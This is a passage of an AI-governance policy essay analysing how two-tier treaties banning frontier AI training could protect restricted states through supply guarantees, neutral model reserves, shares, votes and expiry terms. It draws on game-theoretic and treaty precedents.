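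A supplier could still evade the guarantee by making the service worse instead of ending it. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, the supplier can choose how old a model to share, how fast to run it, how heavily to filter the answers and how closely to monitor the users. Kenyan hospitals might end up with a slow model two generations old, even though the supplier had never cut them off. The guarantee should therefore promise the same models, at the same speed, that domestic customers get.

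The guarantee also needs an exception for emergencies. If terrorists are using a model to attack a water system, the supplier must be able to stop them at once. To keep the supplier from using the exception to evade the guarantee, the agreement could limit suspensions to a few days and to particular users rather than a whole country, and waive the penalty only if an independent tribunal agreed that there was an emergency. With this exception, the guarantee reduces safety very little, because the supplier keeps the model.

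However, the guarantee may not last. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that a state far enough ahead in AI might be able to break almost any commitment with little harm to itself, because it would be too rich to care about losing the deposit and too well defended to fear retaliation.

### A copy at home

Running models on its own computers protects a state even if a supplier breaks its promises. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights of open models and regularly test whether critical services can switch to them. They estimate that the staff needed to evaluate and operate the models would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The developer of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open model, recommends running it on at least 64 chips.

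Building states might worry that a country would use those chips for forbidden training, but a modest national facility would be too slow to train a new frontier model. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in a training run. At that speed, 64 of them would take more than a thousand years to reach the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in Forethought's draft treaty, and ten thousand would take about eight years.

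The weights are the larger danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than training the model did. A developer could instead install a closed model, with its weights encrypted, on sealed machines in the restricted state. If the machines need new permission from the developer every month, the developer can still switch them off by withholding it. Otherwise, the host government can spend years trying to break the seal on machines in its own building.

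### A copy in neutral hands

An international body could hold copies of the models and run them for any state whose supplier had stopped serving it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would promote access to the most advanced systems, and compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank. Ho and colleagues see the dual-use nature of the technology as the main difficulty, because the Collaborative might not be able to distribute its best systems widely. A body that ran the models itself and gave states access over the internet would not have to distribute copies.

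To be more useful in a dispute than the fuel bank, an AI reserve should open whenever a supplier stops the service for any reason, unless a tribunal has found that the customer broke the ban on building. No single state that is allowed to build should be able to keep the reserve closed.

Cryptography can help with this. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members, for example by Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member gets a different point elsewhere on the line. A member can't work out the secret from one point, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two members can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret. More complicated curves allow any number of holders and any threshold for how many must combine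 their points.

Suppose three building states, three restricted states and three neutral states each hold one share, and any five shares unlock the reserve. The restricted states can then open it with the help of two neutral states, and the builders can keep it closed only if two neutral states side with them. In Forethought's version, the founding members hold all the parts, which protects them from one another and from thieves but doesn't help a restricted state they have jointly decided to exclude.

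A reserve gives thieves another target, so it would need security as good as the developer's. Builders could also let it go out of date by depositing old models. The body should receive each new model on the day of its release and compare its answers with those of the model on sale to check that they are the same model.

### Suppliers that cannot act together

Suppose two suppliers each have a 10% chance of cutting a state off in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If they answer to the same government, or belong to the same treaty and punish together, the chance is still 10%. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open model. They point out that American national-security agencies have similar instructions, under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, to use several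 suppliers and keep control of their own systems. Bioni and colleagues add that public contracts should require portable data and compatible systems, without which a second supplier is of little use when it is needed.

But the ban is largely meant to reduce the number of builders, and each independent supplier that an agreement preserves for its customers' sake adds another builder. A single joint project would be safest in this respect, but its customers would have no other supplier. Having several companies sell the project's models would partly make up for this by keeping prices down, though a political decision to cut off access would still stop all of them from selling.

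### Secure supply and dangerous capability

The terms that best protect a restricted state against a cutoff also give it the capability that the ban was meant to contain. If a supplier cannot take a model back after a quarrel with the recipient, it also cannot take it back when the recipient, or someone who steals the model, adapts it to attack power grids. Better drafting does not remove this conflict, because the building state fears the same irrevocability that the restricted state wants.

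*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which significantly strengthens the recipient. It argues that benefits alone may not persuade a state to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. For example, if China stopped development in exchange for access and the United States then broke the agreement, China could be left with very little. Dennis and colleagues find a similar trade-off among the forms of sharing they consider, and expect a full scheme to combine several.

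*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues at Oxford (2025), defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer together with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The framework also sets out what poorer countries need to have in place before they can use what they receive.

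*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion piece from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes mechanisms that are mostly for civil uses. They include public datasets and efficient open models that countries could adapt for farming or health, with India's national supercomputers as a possible first hub. Patent pools and cheaper licences for poorer countries, which have widened access to medicines, could do the same for proprietary AI. A review led by developing countries would record which systems had helped or harmed people there. These measures are compatible with a ban on frontier training because a good model for reading chest X-rays, for example, is no use for attacking a power grid.

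The conflict is therefore much milder for civil services than for cyber defence. A restricted state could own specialised or older models for civil services, but for cyber defence it can probably expect no more than a guarantee backed by a neutral reserve.

### When sharing knowledge keeps the peace

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, used game theory to study when a state that is ahead in AI would share knowledge with a rival that stopped its own research in return. In their model, no court enforces the bargain, so each side keeps to it only while doing so serves its interests better than racing.

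One of the two states begins with more knowledge than the other. In each period, a state can spend 1 on research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. A breakthrough comes after an unknown number of discoveries, giving the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting loss. Until then, each piece of knowledge is worth α per period to a state that alone has it, or half that to each state if both have it.

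Under the pact, the leader makes a discovery and hands over one older piece of knowledge, which keeps the gap constant. If it fails to share, or the follower does any research, the pact ends for good. Take α = 0.9, a value that Stafford and Trager use, and suppose the leader has seven pieces of knowledge and the follower five. The leader receives

5 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.05

per period. If it makes an eighth discovery and shares an older one, it gets 4.5. If it shares nothing, it gets 4.95. Sharing therefore costs the leader 0.45 a period, and it will accept this only to avoid something worse, such as the follower's accidents or a real chance of losing the race.

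In the example that uses these figures, the pact holds only when the gap is exactly two. At a gap of one, the follower would rather race because it might win, and at three or more, the leader would rather race because it no longer fears losing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. High stakes contribute to it, since the leader shares only out of fear of losing. When they cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, no gap made the leader willing to share.

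The pattern changes with α, the value of ordinary AI. If α is low, a distant follower drops out without being offered anything. If accidents would do enough harm, the leader will share even with a very distant follower to prevent it from causing one. If α is too high, both states race regardless of the gap between them. Woodward and Rogoyski report $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025, which suggests that α is now very high, though the model's units do not convert to dollars.

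Sharing can therefore also set off a race. If the leader in the example handed over two pieces of knowledge instead of one for its eighth discovery, the gap would shrink from two to one and the follower would start racing. A building state that wants to keep a pact with a close rival should share steadily and stay the same distance ahead, but a restricted state would hardly consider that equal standing.

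Money works differently from sharing the technology. If the leader pays a yearly sum and shares nothing, the gap widens until the leader has no reason to pay. The follower can see this coming and will go back to racing shortly before the payments stop. The leader can see that too, so it stops paying earlier still, and the same reasoning rules out every payment back to the first. A lump sum fails because the follower can take it and keep racing. Stafford and Trager find that yearly payments fail in this way when discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far off. When discoveries are slow, payments can hold, and in some cases they work where sharing does not. Stafford and Trager also mention access to the technology over the internet, which would compensate the follower without teaching it how the technology works. Such access should have the same weakness as money, because it does not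 keep the follower close behind the leader.

A pact is still possible under some conditions when monitoring is poor. This holds in a variant where the follower can research secretly. It also holds in one where the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares on a fixed schedule.

The model has only two states and leaves out war and sabotage, so it is a better guide to a bargain between the United States and China than to one with Kenya. Kenya is so far behind that the leader needn't fear a race with it. Stafford and Trager see the same logic in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Americans and Soviets first negotiated only a ban on spreading weapons. They added promises of civil nuclear help from late 1967, after other states objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade. States far from a bomb also got these promises because everyone signed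 the same text, which is a good reason for Kenya to negotiate alongside France.

### Shares instead of yearly payments

A restricted state that owns shares in an AI project does not depend on a foreign parliament to approve its funding each year. But the founders could still make those shares worthless by issuing new ones cheaply to themselves, reinvesting the profits indefinitely, or having the project sell its models at cost to American companies that kept all the profit. To prevent this, the agreement could base the state's payment on revenue from the final customers and forbid the sale of new shares below the market price.

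Handing over all the shares at once would have the weakness that Stafford and Trager describe in lump sums. The shares could instead pass to the state gradually, say a twentieth each year for twenty years. After eight years the state would own 40% of its allotment outright. If it then secretly trained a forbidden model, it would lose the other 60%. If the supplier cut the state off without cause, the state would receive that 60% immediately. A neutral custodian would have to hold the shares that had not yet been transferred.

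Owning shares doesn't give anyone a dangerous model, but it affects safety indirectly. Shareholders profit when the project grows, so restricted states with large holdings might vote for faster development than they would otherwise want.

### Votes that can change something

Votes are the most direct remedy for lost standing, if they can affect a result. In Forethought's draft, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, what values to train into it, and which countries are in good standing. The United States would hold 52%, so it could block any of these decisions. Even if the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carried votes, and countries outside the founding group bought all of the 23% for sale, together they would have 33%, just short of the third they would need to block anything.

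A double majority, like the one on the ozone fund's executive committee, would help restricted states more than a few extra percentage points of the vote. For instance, a decision to exclude a country could require both a majority of the building states and a majority of the restricted ones.

More vetoes slow a project down. Delay is arguably safer when deploying a new model but dangerous when withdrawing a faulty one, so stopping should take fewer votes than starting. Forethought would go further and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. If the same switch stopped both training and the service to customers, one angry government could cut off every hospital that relied on the project. Separate switches would let a minority halt training while the service continued.

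The United States might ignore a vote it had lost, so Forethought proposes placing half the computing power in other founding countries. It also suggests a milder variant, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy them if the others break the agreement. A restricted state with no chips would have to rely on a founder to act for it.

### What restricted states may still build

A right to do research and train smaller models preserves skills, and it also keeps a state able to resume building if the agreement collapses. Its cost in safety grows with time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. Over five years that makes a factor of

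2^(60/8) ≈ 180,

so if the trend continued, a run at Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would then achieve what would take about 1.8 × 10²⁹ today. A fixed limit gradually stops being a ban on dangerous models.

Building states will want to lower the limit on what restricted states may still build, and Forethought's draft lets the project do so. A restricted state could then lose its remaining right to build through a series of technical adjustments. It should insist that the limit be lowered only after evidence of danger is published and a double majority approves, and that it be compensated for any work it has to stop as a result.

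### Limits on the building states

Restricted states would have much less to complain about if the builders accepted the same limit, as under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. A two-tier agreement can't go that far, but it could bind the builders in other ways. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers promises that controls built into AI chips might help to enforce. A balance-of-power guarantee would require the leading state to forgo a major advantage or share it, which the paper calls "a big ask". Under a narrower sovereignty guarantee, the leading state would promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons that threaten them.

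Leading states would much prefer the narrower promise if they could make it credible. It would protect Kenya from attack, but not from a supplier's prices or an AI accident in California. It is also harder to check than a limit on training. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's power use, but they can't easily tell how a model will be used, because the same model may design a missile defence or a bridge. A building state could therefore keep the capability and deny any intention to use it.

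### When the ban ends

A treaty with no provision for ending it is hard to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from such a treaty only if all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also release a state, but only under narrow conditions. A restricted state that overlooks this could agree to a permanent ban without realizing it.

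*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training. A fixed date is easy to verify, but the danger may not have passed by then. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is a more accurate test, though experts may disagree about whether the world has met it. Several years without serious AI accidents would be weak evidence, since the record would cover only the permitted systems. Somebody who wanted the limit to continue could also stage an accident.

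Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four months' notice.

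That proposal assumes a limit that binds NATO members and China alike. In a two-tier agreement, the renewal rule would favour one side or the other. If the ban ends unless restricted states agree to renew it, the builders have to offer them decent terms every five years. The builders could keep the ban forever if ending it required everyone's agreement. An automatic end could be dangerous if negotiations failed for reasons unrelated to safety, but short extensions like Finke's two years reduce that risk.

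The notice period is more troubling. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so the leading signatories could respond before an outsider caught up. France would need years to catch up, so it would gain little from being able to leave on four months' notice. But the United States could leave on the same terms and end a twenty-year guarantee of access in four months. An agreement between unequal states should therefore set different exit terms for them. If a building state leaves, the others should be free to build at once, and it should have to keep supplying them for several years.

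Letting states leave the agreement would reduce safety. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a nuclear bomb. An agreement can require a departing state to return chips and equipment, but the state's engineers would keep what they had learned.

Provisional terms sometimes change. Under the 1964 interim agreement that created Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought bases its draft, the American member held about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote at 40%. Forethought's draft also promises a permanent arrangement but has no rule for what happens if the parties can't agree on one. It needs such a rule, since the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that the builders will be slow to agree to permanent terms.

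### Two complete packages

Suppose building states offer only services. They sell online access to their best models at half price, run courses on using them, and keep the right to suspend access. The arrangement has no end date.

The second package is an improved version of Forethought's scheme. Restricted states pay more for access but receive shares over twenty years. They vote under a double-majority rule and may train models below the limit. They also keep their own copies of two-year-old models, while a neutral reserve holds the newer ones. The ban ends after five years unless restricted states agree to renew it.

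| Loss | Services only | Ownership, votes and expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Income from ownership | Partly replaced, through more productive firms | Largely replaced, if the shares are big enough |
| Skills learned by building | Only skills in using AI | Kept, except for frontier training |
| Influence over values and languages | Whatever the supplier allows | A vote on new models and full control of older ones |
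| Security and bargaining power | Good defences until a cutoff, no bargaining power | Weaker defences during a cutoff, some bargaining power |
| Standing as an equal | Lost for as long as the ban lasts | Partly restored, with a chance to renegotiate |

The second package can be better for a state even if it leaves the state slightly poorer in a normal year. Suppose the first package, services alone, brings a state's income to 113, and the second brings it to 112 because the state has to pay for its own machines and staff. A year's cutoff reduces income to 90 under the first package and to 104 under the second. If the chance of a cutoff is q, average income is 113 − 23q under the first package and 112 − 8q under the second, so the second is better when q is above one in fifteen. The second package is also better than being free to build as long as q is below 25%, compared with 13% for services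 alone.

Kenya might reasonably accept the half-price services, at least if it expected few cutoffs and had urgent uses for the savings. France would be foolish to accept them, because it would give up an industry in exchange for a discount.

Building states would object most to the local copies. If they considered even a two-year-old model too dangerous to release, they could drop the copies and keep the shares, the votes and the expiry date, none of which gives anyone a model while the ban lasts. A restricted state would then depend on the neutral reserve if its access were cut off, and would have to decide how far it trusted the neutral states to open the reserve against the wishes of Washington or Beijing.
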